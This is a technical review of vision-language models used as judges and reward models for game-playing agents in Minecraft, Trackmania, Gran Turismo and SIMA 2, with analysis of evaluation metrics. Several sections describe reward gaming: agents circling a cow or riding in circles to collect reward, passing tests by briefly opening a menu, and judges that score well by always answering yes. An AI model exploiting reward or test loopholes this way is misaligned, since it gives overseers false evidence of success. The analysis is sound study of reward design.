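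The second model takes two images and outputs a relative reward. A small network turns each image into a list of 128 numbers, and another network uses both lists to estimate whether the second image is an improvement on the first. During play, the model compares the current frame with the one 16 steps earlier, which is less than a second at the game's normal speed.

The system makes every comparison in both orders to guard against order effects. The agent gets a relative reward if the two answers agree that the view has improved, or a penalty if they agree that it has worsened, but only when the model's confidence exceeds 0.52. That threshold is barely above even odds, so requiring the two answers to agree presumably filters out more comparisons than the threshold does.

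This check also handles ties. In training, "no difference" counts as "the second image is not better", so the model should answer "not better" in both orders when two views are nearly identical. Those answers don't agree on a winner, so the agent gets no reward.

The final reward is a weighted sum:

$$r_t = \alpha\, r_{\text{abs}}(o_t) + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{rel}}(o_{t-16},\, o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the current frame, and α is 0.5 in all the main experiments. Suppose the absolute score is 0.6 and progress counts as +1. An agent that stands in front of a cow without moving still gets a reward of 0.3, while one that is getting closer gets 0.8.

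The VLM receives one image from each moment rather than a video clip. The researchers chose single images because VLMs judge longer sets of images and video less reliably. Comparing frames 16 steps apart lets the reward reflect some change over time without requiring the VLM to follow motion. This suits the four Minecraft tasks fairly well, since a shorn sheep looks different from a woolly one, and a full bucket looks different from an empty one. A single image would be less useful for judging how the agent fought.

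### RingWorld

The argument for relative rewards uses a toy example called RingWorld, in which the agent should keep moving around a ring of positions. Suppose the ring has four positions, A to D, which a reward model scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5.

An agent rewarded for its current state settles at C, where it receives 0.9 at every step, because going round the ring would give it an average of only 0.5 per step.

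Rewarding the agent for the change in score means it no longer gains by standing still, but it gains nothing by completing a lap either. The four steps of a lap earn +0.2, +0.5, −0.4 and −0.3, which add up to zero. The total would be zero with any other scores too, because each lap ends at the score it started from.

A judge that compares pairs of positions can prefer B to A, C to B, D to C, and A to D. If each of these answers earns +1, going from A through B, C and D back to A earns 4, and the agent keeps repeating the loop. No set of scores can reproduce the four answers, since A would need a higher score than itself. A reward model trained on them with the Bradley-Terry formula minimizes its loss, at 0.69 per comparison, by giving every position the same score, so the agent would learn nothing from it.

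However, the gap between the two frames has to suit the length of the ring. If a lap takes 16 steps, a comparison with the frame 16 steps earlier always shows the same place twice. If a lap takes 20 steps, an agent that moves 16 steps forward appears to have moved 4 steps back, much as a wheel on film can seem to turn backward.

None of the ten tasks in the experiments is a ring. Hunting comes closest, because the cow runs away after a hit and the agent has to approach it again. A successful hit therefore makes the view worse, so both of VLM-AR3L's rewards may fall just after the agent has done the right thing. The hand-written reward in the original MineCLIP experiments handled this case by rewarding the agent for getting closer to the cow than ever before and resetting that record after every hit.

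### Rewards for going in circles

A reward that keeps an agent moving round a ring can also keep it circling when it should finish. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded an agent for driving a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away, so it learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

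Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the added reward. Their remedy is potential-based shaping, which Müller and Kudenko later applied with a VLM-trained score as the potential $\Phi$. Over a stretch of $T$ steps, the added rewards cancel except at the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

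With a discount factor below 1, the first term on the right approaches zero as play continues. This leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, so the same policy is still best.

Klassen (2016), in lecture slides with the same title as the paper, works through a small example without discounting. A bicycle has four positions in a row and a goal at the end. Each step along the row earns a reward of −1, and the step into the goal earns 100. A designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step along the row toward the goal. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and it does best by never reaching the goal. If the bonus instead comes from potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions, a step back loses an additional 3 and earns −4. Going forward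 and back then earns −2, the same as without the bonus.

The score differences in RingWorld are almost potential-based. With discounting, they lack the factor γ, and the difference is itself a small absolute reward:

$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big(\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big) + (1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s')$$

At a γ of 0.99, the agent receives 1% of the new state's score at every step in addition to the safe part.

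VLM-AR3L's relative reward is much further from this form, because the pairwise answers need not come from any single score. A judge that ranked every pair of images correctly would not solve the problem. The agent could still exploit the fact that the judge compares only what is on the screen. Suppose, for illustration, that progress earns +1, a setback −1 and no change 0. An agent could then repeat the following circuit:

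1. It walks towards a cow for 100 steps and earns about 100.
2. It turns its back on the cow. For the next 16 steps the current view is worse than the earlier one, which costs it 16.
3. It walks away with only grass in view. One patch of grass is no better than another, so this costs nothing.
4. It turns round, earns about 16 as the cow comes back into view, and starts again.

The agent gains about 100 in reward per circuit without milking the cow. The absolute reward doesn't prevent this, since the agent receives it for being close to the cow whether or not it uses the bucket. If milking the cow ends the episode, the agent loses the reward it could have collected afterwards.

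The success rates in Minecraft suggest that the agents did not settle into such circuits. Episodes last at most 500 steps, which is only enough time for two or three circuits, and an agent that spends its time near a cow is likely to milk it at some point. But the experiments are a weak test, because the success rates come from the best checkpoint of each training run. An agent that first learned to milk the cow and later learned to circle it would still get full credit.

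Potential-based shaping would remove the incentive to circle, but it is normally added to a success reward, and VLM-AR3L, like RL-VLM-F, is meant for tasks without one. Used alone, the shaping would give every policy the same return, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the agent would have no reason to prefer one policy over another.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* shows that adding a reward without the guarantee may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the task. Such a reward may still be safe for a particular task, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the reward changes that leave that task's best policies unchanged. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* points out that most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has used simpler shaping rewards that lack the guarantee. The practical risk therefore depends on whether the agent can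 find a loop of actions that keeps adding reward, and a game with free movement gives it many loops to try.

### Judging pairs of Minecraft images

To choose a judge, the researchers assembled 100 pairs of images for each task. The second image was closer to the goal in half of the pairs, and in the other half it was further away or there was no visible difference.

Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model from December 2024, labelled 76% to 82% of the pairs correctly on the four Minecraft tasks when it had to answer at once. Several open models were near chance on many of the ten tasks, although a few did very well on particular tasks. Phi-3.5 reached 90% on both milking and shearing, and DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny, with about 3 billion parameters, reached 85% on the spider task. MineCLIP scored between 39% and 56%, close to chance, but it learned from video clips and may be at a disadvantage with still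 images.

At an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so the data don't show whether Gemini or DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny is better on the spider task. The researchers also tried several prompts on the same pairs, so each model's best figure is somewhat inflated. The scoring also favours cautious judges, because "unsure" counts as correct whenever the second image is not an improvement, even if the first image is plainly better. A judge that always answered "unsure" would score 50%.

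### Success rates

The next table shows each judge's label accuracy and the success rate of the agents that VLM-AR3L trained with that judge. MiniCPM-o 2.6 is another open model. All figures are percentages, and the accuracies are for the prompt used in training.

| Task | Gemini 2.0 Flash: labels | Agent | Phi-3.5: labels | Agent | MiniCPM-o 2.6: labels | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight a spider | 82 | 85 | 63 | 83 | 53 | 52 |
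| Milk a cow | 78 | 95 | 90 | 81 | 72 | 43 |
| Shear a sheep | 80 | 70 | 90 | 53 | 72 | 33 |
| Hunt a cow | 76 | 52 | 66 | 37 | 53 | 19 |

More accurate labels did not always produce a better agent. Phi-3.5 labelled the milking and shearing pairs more accurately than Gemini, but agents trained using its labels succeeded less often at both tasks. Those agents' results also varied a lot between runs, with a spread of 34 points on shearing, so part of the gap may be chance. On the glass-of-water task, only 58% of Gemini's labels were correct with the prompt used for training, but the agent still reached 100% success.

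RL-VLM-F matched VLM-AR3L on the six simpler tasks but did substantially worse in Minecraft. The researchers attribute this to its reliance on scores for single states, which have to remain meaningful when the agent reaches views unlike those in the labelled pairs. Both methods use Gemini as the judge, so this comparison is the clearest evidence for the relative reward. MineCLIP's score did not provide a reliable reward.

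Agents trained with a dense hand-written reward based on the true distance to the animal succeeded at milking a cow 38% of the time, compared with 95% for VLM-AR3L. On most other tasks, the two methods did about equally well. A reward for success alone gave the agents too little to learn from in milking, shearing and hunting.

The 38% reflects the hand-written reward as much as the judge. In the original MineCLIP experiments, a reward of the same design led to 62.8% success at milking. It gave 10 for each unit of distance the agent moved closer to the cow and 200 for the milk. The VLM-AR3L experiments used 0.1 and 10. For a cow five units away, the whole approach was worth a quarter as much as the milk in the original experiments and a twentieth as much in the later ones. The agents' training differed in other ways too, but tuning these weights might have closed much of the gap.

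MineCLIP was also at a disadvantage. The original MineCLIP agents repeatedly imitated their own best episodes, but the VLM-AR3L comparison left out this step for every method, so the researchers warn that their MineCLIP results are not directly comparable with the original ones. They also used MineCLIP's raw output as the reward, without the correction for random guessing that had mattered a lot in the original experiments.

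The comparison left out CLIP4MC because its trained model was not publicly available. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, agents trained with CLIP4MC came within about 12 percentage points of VLM-AR3L's success rates on all four tasks, but they also received a reward for success. VLM-AR3L's main advantage may therefore be that it works without a success reward. It still benefits from Minecraft video, since its agents process game images with MineCLIP's image encoder, which was trained on such video.

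All these success rates come from the best checkpoints of only three training runs per agent. An agent that succeeds half the time has a 1 in 32 chance of a perfect score in a five-episode test, and an 80% chance of at least one perfect score in 50 such tests. If the reported rates come from the same episodes used to choose the checkpoints, they are too high.

The reported five episodes per run also can't be right for every task, because the average of three runs would then have to be a multiple of one fifteenth, and 95% is not. Twenty episodes per run would fit and would make the Minecraft figures more precise, but choosing the best checkpoint would still inflate them. With 20 episodes at each of 50 checkpoints, an agent that succeeds half the time would typically have a best result of about 75%.

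The Minecraft training was also limited to one generated world, on sunflower plains, although the agent started from different places. The reward model therefore learned to recognise progress against only one kind of background.

### Changing parts of the reward

The simplest relative reward would be the VLM's own judgment, at every step, of which of two frames is better. The researchers tested this with Phi-3.5 as the judge, and the agents did worse than those with a trained relative reward model. They attribute the difference to noise. A VLM may give inconsistent answers about very similar pairs, whereas a small network trained on many labels has to find a pattern that fits most of them, so random errors partly cancel out. Training would not remove errors that the VLM makes consistently, because the network would learn them as part of the pattern.

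The test doesn't show that a trained model is better with every judge. Phi-3.5's labels were 50% correct on the pole-balancing and glass-of-water tasks with the prompt used for training, so the trained model had a lot of noise to average out. A more consistent VLM might do as well when its judgments are used directly.

Querying the VLM directly would still take longer, because it requires a query at every step, while the trained reward model needs one for every 20 steps. Phi-3.5 takes 0.38 seconds per query on one graphics card, so the queries for a million steps would take more than four days with direct querying and about five hours with a reward model.

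Another version dropped the relative model and rewarded the agent for the change in its absolute score. This also did worse, because real progress over 16 steps is usually small and the difference between two scores contains the errors of both. This version was the closest to potential-based shaping, but the protection against loops that such shaping offers is of little use if the agent can't tell progress from noise.

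Removing the check on image order markedly lowered performance across the tasks. Without the check, the agent receives rewards from comparisons between nearly identical views, and any bias the VLM has toward the first or second image directly affects the agent's training.

The researchers also trained agents on each of the two rewards alone. The absolute reward did best on tasks with a clear overall measure of progress, and the relative reward was more useful when the order of the states was ambiguous or the task was long. The weighted sum of the two was best or nearly best on most tasks. Performance depended little on the exact weights, but it fell when one reward had almost no weight. Changing the 16-step gap made no significant difference, as one might expect on tasks where the agent usually has only one animal to approach.

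## Reading events in racing games frame by frame

VLM-AR3L's judge had to decide which of two views of a cow showed more progress. The questions in racing games are narrower, such as whether a car is touching a wall, and the answers can change within a few frames. In *VLMs for Videogame Data Annotation*, Schmid and Frosio (2026) of NVIDIA tested how well VLMs answer these questions about Trackmania. Their Trackmania agent learns from such answers.

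### Three questions about a quarter of a second

The VLM receives five consecutive frames, which cover a quarter of a second, and one question about whether the car is in the middle of the road, whether it is moving forward, or whether it is hitting the side barriers. The prompt includes instructions to focus on the car, road, kerbs and walls and to ignore the grass and sky. The VLM must answer with a whole number, where 100 means clear evidence of a yes, 0 means no and 50 means complete uncertainty. For a longer recording, the system queries the VLM on overlapping sequences and fills in the values between the answers.

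One person labelled 5,500 frames, about four and a half minutes of play, as the ground truth. They watched the recording at half speed and pressed the space bar whenever the answer to a question was yes, which took less than an hour for all three questions. Some labels are probably a little late, because at half speed a reaction time of a quarter of a second delays a label by two or three frames, and some barrier hits last only a few frames.

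The table shows results at a resolution of 512 pixels for OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.4, the open model Qwen3.5 and two NVIDIA models. F1 combines precision, the share of the judge's yes answers that are right, with recall, the share of true cases that the judge finds. The correlation measures how closely the judge's answers follow the labels. F1 and the correlation are both multiplied by 100. The last row gives the approximate F1 of a judge that always answers yes, calculated from how often yes was the right answer.

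| Judge | Middle: F1 | Correlation | Forward: F1 | Correlation | Barrier: F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.4 | 81.4 | 80.0 | 93.3 | 34.2 | 70.4 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3.5 | 79.3 | 62.0 | 95.3 | 59.1 | 39.3 | 38.7 |
| Nemotron3-Omni | 81.1 | 57.9 | 93.0 | 4.8 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Nemotron2-12B | 76.0 | 39.9 | 93.1 | – | 21.3 | 31.1 |
| Always yes | 71 | – | 93 | – | 20 | – |

The judges differed most on barrier hits. ChatGPT-5.4 found 92% of the frames with a hit, although 43% of the frames it flagged had none. Qwen3.5 found 35% and Nemotron3-Omni found 0.2%. Nemotron3-Omni was still more accurate than Qwen3.5 (88.7% against 87.9%) because about 89% of the frames had no hit, and a judge that always answers no would be right on all of those.

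### Why a score of 93 can mean nothing

The forward question has the opposite imbalance, since the car moves forward in about 87% of the frames. F1 is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where TP counts the correct yes answers, FP the false alarms and FN the misses. Take 1,000 frames, with the car moving forward in 871 of them. A judge that always answers yes gets 871 correct yes answers, 129 false alarms and no misses, so its F1 is 1,742 / 1,871, or 0.93. It has learned nothing about the car. Nemotron2-12B scored 93.1 in just this way, and its correlation is blank because a correlation is undefined when one of the two quantities never changes.

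The F1 formula leaves out correct "no" answers, which matter most here because a designer would ask the question to find the moments when the car is stuck or reversing. The published precision and recall imply that Qwen3.5 recognised about 35% of those frames and ChatGPT-5.4 only about 7%, yet their F1 scores differ by just 2 points.

Chicco and Jurman (2020) give a medical example in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*. Of 100 people, 91 are ill, and a test detects 90 of them but also labels all nine healthy people ill. Its F1 is 0.95, but its MCC, the correlation between its results and the truth, is −0.03. They recommend the MCC because it is high only when a test does well on both groups.

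Schmid and Frosio give F1 the most weight, but they also report correlations and warn that a low correlation can mean the judge always gives the same answer. The correlations appear to use the judge's percentages instead of its yes-or-no verdicts, so they can capture information that F1 misses. At 256 pixels, ChatGPT-5.4 answered yes to the forward question for almost every frame and scored an F1 of 93.2, yet its correlation was 51.5. Its percentages must have tended to fall when the car stopped, though seldom far enough to count as a no, so an agent rewarded with the percentage itself could still learn from those drops.

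The imbalance also makes the models harder to compare. Kimi-k2.5, another open model, scored 84.0 on the middle question, 76.9 on the forward question and 55.3 on the barrier question. Schmid and Frosio prefer it to Qwen3.5 for the middle and barrier questions. But its figures imply that the car was moving forward in about 66% of the frames it was shown, instead of 87%, so it seems to have judged different footage. Always answering yes on that footage would score 79 on the forward question, slightly more than Kimi-k2.5 did.

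### Resolution, sequence length and batched questions

ChatGPT-5.4 detected 24% of barrier hits at 128 pixels, 85% at 256 and 92% at 512. But it also raised more false alarms at 512 pixels than at 256, so its F1 score rose only from 69.4 to 70.4, while the tokens used per question rose from 696 to 1,657. Providers charge by the token, and with three questions for every four new frames, an hour of play would use about 38 million tokens at 256 pixels and 90 million at 512.

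In Schmid and Frosio's tests, Nemotron2-12B's F1 on barriers fell from 43.1 at 128 pixels to 21.3 at 512, even though they conclude that more pixels give better results. Its token count was the same at every resolution, which suggests that the model resizes its images, so the extra pixels may never have reached it in a useful form.

Longer sequences used more tokens and lowered F1. The judge gives one answer for the whole sequence, but the right answer may change between frames. If a car touches the barrier for three frames out of twenty, any single answer is wrong for some frames. A single frame would avoid this but could not show whether the car was moving. Five frames worked well in Trackmania, where the car is fast and the view is clear, but a slower event would need a different length.

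Asking all three questions in one prompt, or batching, saves tokens because the VLM processes the images and instructions only once, but it generally lowered F1. *Read Together, Answer Apart* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared batched and separate answers from 22 VLMs on 1,597 questions about detailed photographs. With batching, each model corrected between 15% and 30% of the answers it had got wrong when asked separately, apparently because reading earlier questions about a scene helped it find the right part of the picture. Models also got wrong some answers that had been right, from about 5% in the strongest models to 31% in the weakest. The net effect ranged from a loss of 12.0 points to a gain of 6.3. Some of the new errors arose while the model was writing an answer and still attending to the other questions, and blocking that attention improved accuracy in 12 of the 14 models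 tested. Whether batching is worthwhile therefore depends on the judge, and a designer has to measure it.

Adding the keys the player was pressing to the prompt was more useful. ChatGPT-5.4's F1 rose from 81.4 to 88.5 on the middle question and from 70.4 to 77.1 on barriers. It raised fewer false alarms about hits but missed more real hits. Qwen3.5 gained about 4 points on both questions, but its correlation on the forward question fell from 59.1 to 36.7. Perhaps it relied on the accelerator key, which a player may also hold down while stuck against a wall.

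Schmid and Frosio also had a program rewrite the prompts and keep those that scored best on labelled examples. This raised ChatGPT-5.4's F1 on the middle question from 78.7 to 86.4 but had little effect on the other two. The starting scores in this test are hard to reconcile with the main results. With its original prompt, the model scored 57.0 on barrier hits here but 70.4 there, so differences of a few points between judges or prompts may mean little.

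### Old damage and invented cars

Wreckfest, a demolition-derby game, is much harder for these judges than Trackmania. Many cars share the track, the damage looks realistic, and the test footage shows the road from the driver's position rather than from behind the car. ChatGPT-5.4, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron3-Omni scored between 11 and 16 on barrier hits and between 10 and 42 on the middle question.

Their written explanations show several ways to fail. In one sequence, the car scrapes along the barrier on its left while the screen displays the warning "CRITICAL DAMAGE". ChatGPT-5.4 correctly reported the contact. Nemotron2-12B also reported contact, but it cited the warning and a fire on the bonnet, which only prove that the car crashed at some point. It would presumably report a hit from the same evidence even if the car were on an open road. Qwen3.5 noticed that the warning was already there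 in the first frame and rightly disregarded it, but it found no sparks or sudden change of direction and wrongly concluded that the car had narrowly missed the barrier.

When asked whether the car was in the middle of the road in the same sequence, Nemotron2-12B described other vehicles on both sides of it, although there were none. In another sequence, Qwen3.5 explained at length that the car was well to the left of the centre line, then concluded that it was in the middle. The scoring prompt allowed the judge to return only a number from 0 to 100, which would hide a contradiction like this one.

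VLMs can easily read a warning on the screen, and other tests on games suggest that they tend to pick out such text. *How Far Can VLMs Go for Visual Bug Detection?* (Lu, Senchenko and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to check 19,738 frames from recordings of a shooter for bugs. In a sample of what the model flagged, 47% were error messages printed on the screen, and these were legitimate finds. In Wreckfest the text is also accurate, but it describes earlier damage, and five frames cannot show when that damage happened.

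VLMs have more trouble detecting contact between objects than reading text. In *Evaluating VLMs for Autonomous Agent-Driven Geometry Clipping Detection in Video Game QA*, Celemin, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) asked six VLMs to find frames in which solid objects pass through each other, a common bug, and checked the answers against data from the game engine. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's precision, the share of flagged frames that had a real bug, was 87% when the bug-free frames showed a character in open space and 58% when they showed a character close to a wall or partly hidden. Precision dropped sharply in the other five models too. Celemin and colleagues conclude that the VLMs treat nearness as evidence of contact, which would also fit ChatGPT-5.4's many false alarms about barriers in Trackmania.

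### A correction fitted to an hour of labels

The answers to the three questions are related, since a car in the middle of the road is unlikely to be hitting a barrier. Schmid and Frosio use this in their Reward Annotation Model (RAM), which recalculates each answer from all three:

$$a'_j = w_{1j}\,a_1 + w_{2j}\,a_2 + w_{3j}\,a_3 + b_j$$

Here $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ are the VLM's answers about the middle, forward motion and the barrier, and $a'_j$ is the corrected answer to question $j$. Suppose the correction for the barrier question subtracts half of the answer about the middle from the original barrier answer. If the VLM gives an 80% chance of a hit and a 90% chance that the car is in the middle, the corrected value is 0.80 − 0.45, or 0.35.

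RAM learns its weights from half of the human labels by maximising a version of F1 that works with percentages. It fits only four numbers per question, so a few thousand labelled frames are enough. The next table shows F1 before and after the correction.

| Judge | Middle | Forward | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.4 | 81.4 → 89.9 | 93.3 → 93.1 | 70.4 → 76.2 |
| Qwen3.5 | 79.3 → 82.0 | 95.3 → 95.4 | 39.3 → 51.9 |
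| Nemotron3-Omni | 81.1 → 83.9 | 93.0 → 93.1 | 0.4 → 67.4 |
| Nemotron2-12B | 76.0 → 77.3 | 93.1 → 94.0 | 21.3 → 55.6 |

Nemotron3-Omni's answers about the barrier had almost no correlation with the labels, and multiplying them by a constant could not change that. Nearly all of the improvement from 0.4 to 67.4 must therefore have come from the other two answers, most likely the one about the middle of the road. So the corrected judge detects hits mainly from the car's position. This works on recordings in which cars at the edge usually touch the wall, but an agent penalised by such a judge would also lose reward for driving close to the wall without touching it.

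The correction made ChatGPT-5.4 worse on the forward question, though F1 barely reflects this. The correlation fell from 34.2 to 1.2, so the corrected judge answers yes almost regardless of what the car is doing. Training on F1 encourages this. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that a classifier with no information gets its best expected F1 by always answering yes, however rare the true cases are. A correction that starts from weak answers can also produce a judge that answers yes almost every time.

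RAM also improved the answers to batched questions, and Schmid and Frosio consider this combination the best compromise between quality and cost. Combining the answers of three VLMs helped little more. The mixture used almost three times as many tokens as ChatGPT-5.4 alone and scored slightly lower on barriers, at 73.4. Methods that combine answers without human labels failed on barrier hits. A majority vote scored 21.5, about the same as always answering yes, and a statistical model of the judges' errors scored 0. Some human labelling seems necessary for rare events, although an hour of it was enough here.

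RAM was not enough for Wreckfest, where it raised the best barrier score only from 15.7 to 21.9. Its correction can reuse information from the VLM's answers to the other questions, but those answers were also poor in Wreckfest.

### An agent that takes requests

The agent in the other NVIDIA study learned from Qwen3.5's answers because OpenAI's terms of service forbid using ChatGPT's output to train other AI systems. It learned to imitate players' key presses from only about 21 minutes of recorded human play, with an extra input specifying how much of each reward it should collect over the next 1.5 seconds. A designer can then choose a driving style, such as keeping to the middle, by setting this input high or low.

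The agent does not search for high rewards by trial and error. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the general method with Bayes' rule. In simpler notation, the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$ when the request is for return $R$ is

$$P(a \mid s, R) = P(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(R \mid s, a)}{P(R \mid s)}$$

where $P(a \mid s)$ is how often the players took that action. Suppose players steer left 20% of the time at some point on the track, and the requested return follows 60% of the left turns but only 30% of all actions. The agent should then steer left 0.2 × 0.6 / 0.3, or 40%, of the time. An action that the players never took keeps a probability of zero, whatever the request.

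To test the agent, Schmid and Frosio read the car's position and speed from the game, data they had not used in training. They compared the agent's driving under a high and a low request for the middle of the road with that of an agent trained only to imitate. They averaged the figures over 100 runs.

| Agent | In the middle | Moving forward | Hitting a barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked to keep to the middle | 43% | 87% | 9% |
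| Asked to keep away from the middle | 37% | 87% | 11% |
| No request | 45% | 87% | 5% |

The request had an effect in the right direction. The 43% and the 37% come from the same network with one input changed, so chance differences in training cannot explain the gap. Chance differences between runs might explain it, since the study does not report how much the runs varied. The maps of the car's position are somewhat stronger evidence. They clearly show the expected difference in the first bend, but it tends to disappear after that.

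However, asking the agent to drive in the middle did not make it do so more often than making no request, and the agent that took requests hit the barriers about twice as often as the one trained by plain imitation. A 2-point difference between separately trained networks is too small to interpret, but these results give no reason to prefer the labelled data if the aim is only to drive well or stay in the middle.

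The measure of the middle is also more generous than it sounds. A car gets full credit in the central 40% of the road and partial credit outside it, falling to zero at the edges, so a car that spent equal time at every position across the road would average 70%. All three agents therefore favoured the edges, as racing drivers do when they cut across the kerbs in a bend. If the players rarely stayed in the middle for 1.5 seconds, the agent had few examples that matched the high request.

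Schmid and Frosio attribute the fading effect to small errors that carry the car into situations missing from the recordings. They propose letting the partly trained agent drive, having the VLM label the new play, and training again. They compare this to DAgger, a method in which an expert corrects the agent's actions on its own drives. A VLM that only answers their three questions would give less guidance than that expert, because its answers can show that the agent has left the middle but not which key would have kept it there.

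The experiment cannot separate the judge's errors from the weaknesses of the training. An agent trained in the same way on the car's true positions would have shown how much the VLM's mistakes hurt the agent's performance. Schmid and Frosio report results only for requests about the middle, a question that Qwen3.5 answered fairly well, and not for requests to avoid the barriers, where the judge had missed about two thirds of the hits in the annotation test.

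The agent also learned to estimate the rewards for itself, and Schmid and Frosio suggest that it could replace the VLM as an annotator that takes less compute. Its estimates of forward motion were good, with 93% accuracy, compared with 87% for always answering yes. On barrier hits, its F1 was 26 or 13, depending on the request. It sees frames at 128 pixels, where the sparks from a collision may be invisible, and it learned from labels on only every sixth frame. The request also affected its judgement of whether it was in the middle. When asked to keep to the middle, it reported being there about 80% of the time, almost twice the true figure, which suggests that an annotator should not be told the desired answer.

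### Judging whole drives in Gran Turismo

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, use a VLM to choose between trained agents rather than to judge individual moments. A language model writes several reward functions as code, using values from the racing game such as speed and position. An agent trains on each function, and the VLM, GPT-4.1, then compares the agents in pairs and picks the best. The code supplies the reward at every step, so a collision the VLM misses can affect only the choice between agents.

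GPT-4.1 judged the drives by one sentence: "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". Given both video and recorded game data, it agreed 74% of the time with people who knew the game. Agreement was 71% with the data alone and 63% with video alone, where guessing would give 50%. The people saw only video and agreed with each other 79% of the time, so the video contained evidence that the VLM missed.

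The full system also used comments from one of the researchers after each of its four rounds. In all ten runs, the final agent stayed within limits on contact with other cars and time off the track. In three of them, it also finished higher on average than GT Sophy, an agent that had beaten top human players. When a language model wrote the comments instead, only three of the ten agents stayed within the limits, although one of them outperformed GT Sophy.

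## SIMA 2: Gemini sets the tasks and scores the play

In the Gran Turismo work, a VLM compared whole drives to choose between already trained agents. Google DeepMind gave Gemini a larger role in *SIMA 2*. Gemini watches and scores the agent's attempts at a task, and the agent then trains on them. Gemini can also make up the tasks.

The agent itself is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, which DeepMind chose over the more capable Gemini Pro because it responds faster. It receives the screen image and an instruction, and outputs keyboard and mouse commands. Like a human player, it has no access to the game's internal state. It trained in three research environments and seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky and Valheim. DeepMind kept Minecraft and the Viking survival game ASKA out of training to test how well the agent copes with new games.

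### Training without a judge

The agent first learned to imitate recorded human play, then improved through reinforcement learning on what DeepMind calls verifiable tasks. Each task has a saved game state, an instruction and a function that checks the result. Most tasks came from people who explored from random game states and suggested things to do. To get more, the researchers ran their checking functions over recordings of human play, found the moments when a player had reached a goal, and paired each with a nearby game state. They dropped tasks that people could not finish in time.

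The checking functions supplied the reward in this stage, so Gemini's scores weren't used. In the training games, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and nearly as often as experienced players. These success rates don't measure how well Gemini judges.

### How DeepMind checks success

In the research environments and Minecraft, a program can read the engine's state to check that the agent has lifted a cube or gathered wood. Commercial games generally don't expose this information, so a program instead reads messages and menus on the screen, checks the colours of certain pixels or looks at which keys the agent pressed. When a task's outcome can't be detected in these ways, people judge the attempt from a video.

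The tests for SIMA 1 counted a success as soon as the right text appeared, so an agent clicking through menus at random could pass by briefly opening the right one. In the revised tests, the text has to stay on the screen for several seconds where the task allows it, and some tasks limit how many actions the agent may take after finishing. SIMA 1 scored lower on the revised tests, which also include more multi-step tasks.

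A judge may therefore need to see what happens after the agent reaches the goal. A screenshot of the right menu looks the same whether the agent meant to open it or is about to close it. Even if the agent stays still for several seconds, the evidence is imperfect, because an agent that opened the menu by accident and got stuck would also pass.

People don't always agree on whether an attempt succeeded, so DeepMind collects five independent ratings for each video. If each rater were right 80% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, the majority would be right 94% of the time. Asking one VLM five times would probably help less, because it tends to repeat its mistakes.

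### The self-improvement loop

Gemini's scores come in at a later stage, in which the agent learns from its own play in a new game:

1. Gemini, as the task setter, proposes an instruction that the agent can probably carry out from the current state of the game.
2. The agent tries, and the system records a video.
3. A separate Gemini model, the judge, scores the video from 0 to 100.
4. The attempt and its score go into a bank of experience, which the next generation of the agent trains on.

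DeepMind calls the judge a reward model, although it is a Gemini model rather than a smaller network trained on a judge's answers. Like Motif, the loop relies on judging being easier than playing, so the judge does not need to play well. Without training on gameplay, Gemini Pro completed only 7.0% of the tasks in the training environments, and Flash-Lite completed 3.2%.

The task setter can use the scores to give the agent more practice at its weaker skills, so an error by the judge can harm training in two ways. If the judge overrates the agent's crafting, the agent trains on bad examples of crafting, and the task setter may assign fewer crafting tasks.

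DeepMind does not specify how the agent learns from the scores. The agent might imitate only the attempts that scored well, or treat the scores as returns in reinforcement learning. In both cases, if Gemini scores a failed attempt too highly, the agent becomes more likely to repeat that behaviour.

Unlike the step-by-step rewards of MineCLIP and VLM-AR3L, a single score for the whole attempt prevents an agent from collecting ever more reward by staring at a cow or walking in circles around it, but the reward is sparse.

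### The rubric and its calibration

The judge scores each video against a rubric whose criteria include task completion and directedness (not performing unnecessary actions). A score of 50 or more counts as a success. The rubric resembles a constitution in that one set of written criteria applies to every task, but DeepMind has not published the rubric's wording, and the two criteria it names concern skill rather than conduct.

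The researchers calibrated the judge with a small set of trajectories for which people had chosen the better of two attempts. They adjusted the prompt to make Gemini's scores agree with those choices.

Comparisons like these can test whether the judge ranks attempts correctly, but not whether 50 is the right threshold for success. If people prefer attempt A to attempt B, scores of 80 and 60 fit that preference as well as scores of 40 and 20, but the first pair counts as two successes and the second as two failures. Setting the threshold requires yes-or-no ratings of success. DeepMind also collected such ratings, but *SIMA 2* does not report how Gemini's scores compared with them.

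Combining completion and directedness in one score also makes it harder to interpret. Depending on the weights, a 45 could mean that the agent went straight to the berries but failed to pick them, or that it picked them after a long detour.

### Higher scores in ASKA and Genie 3

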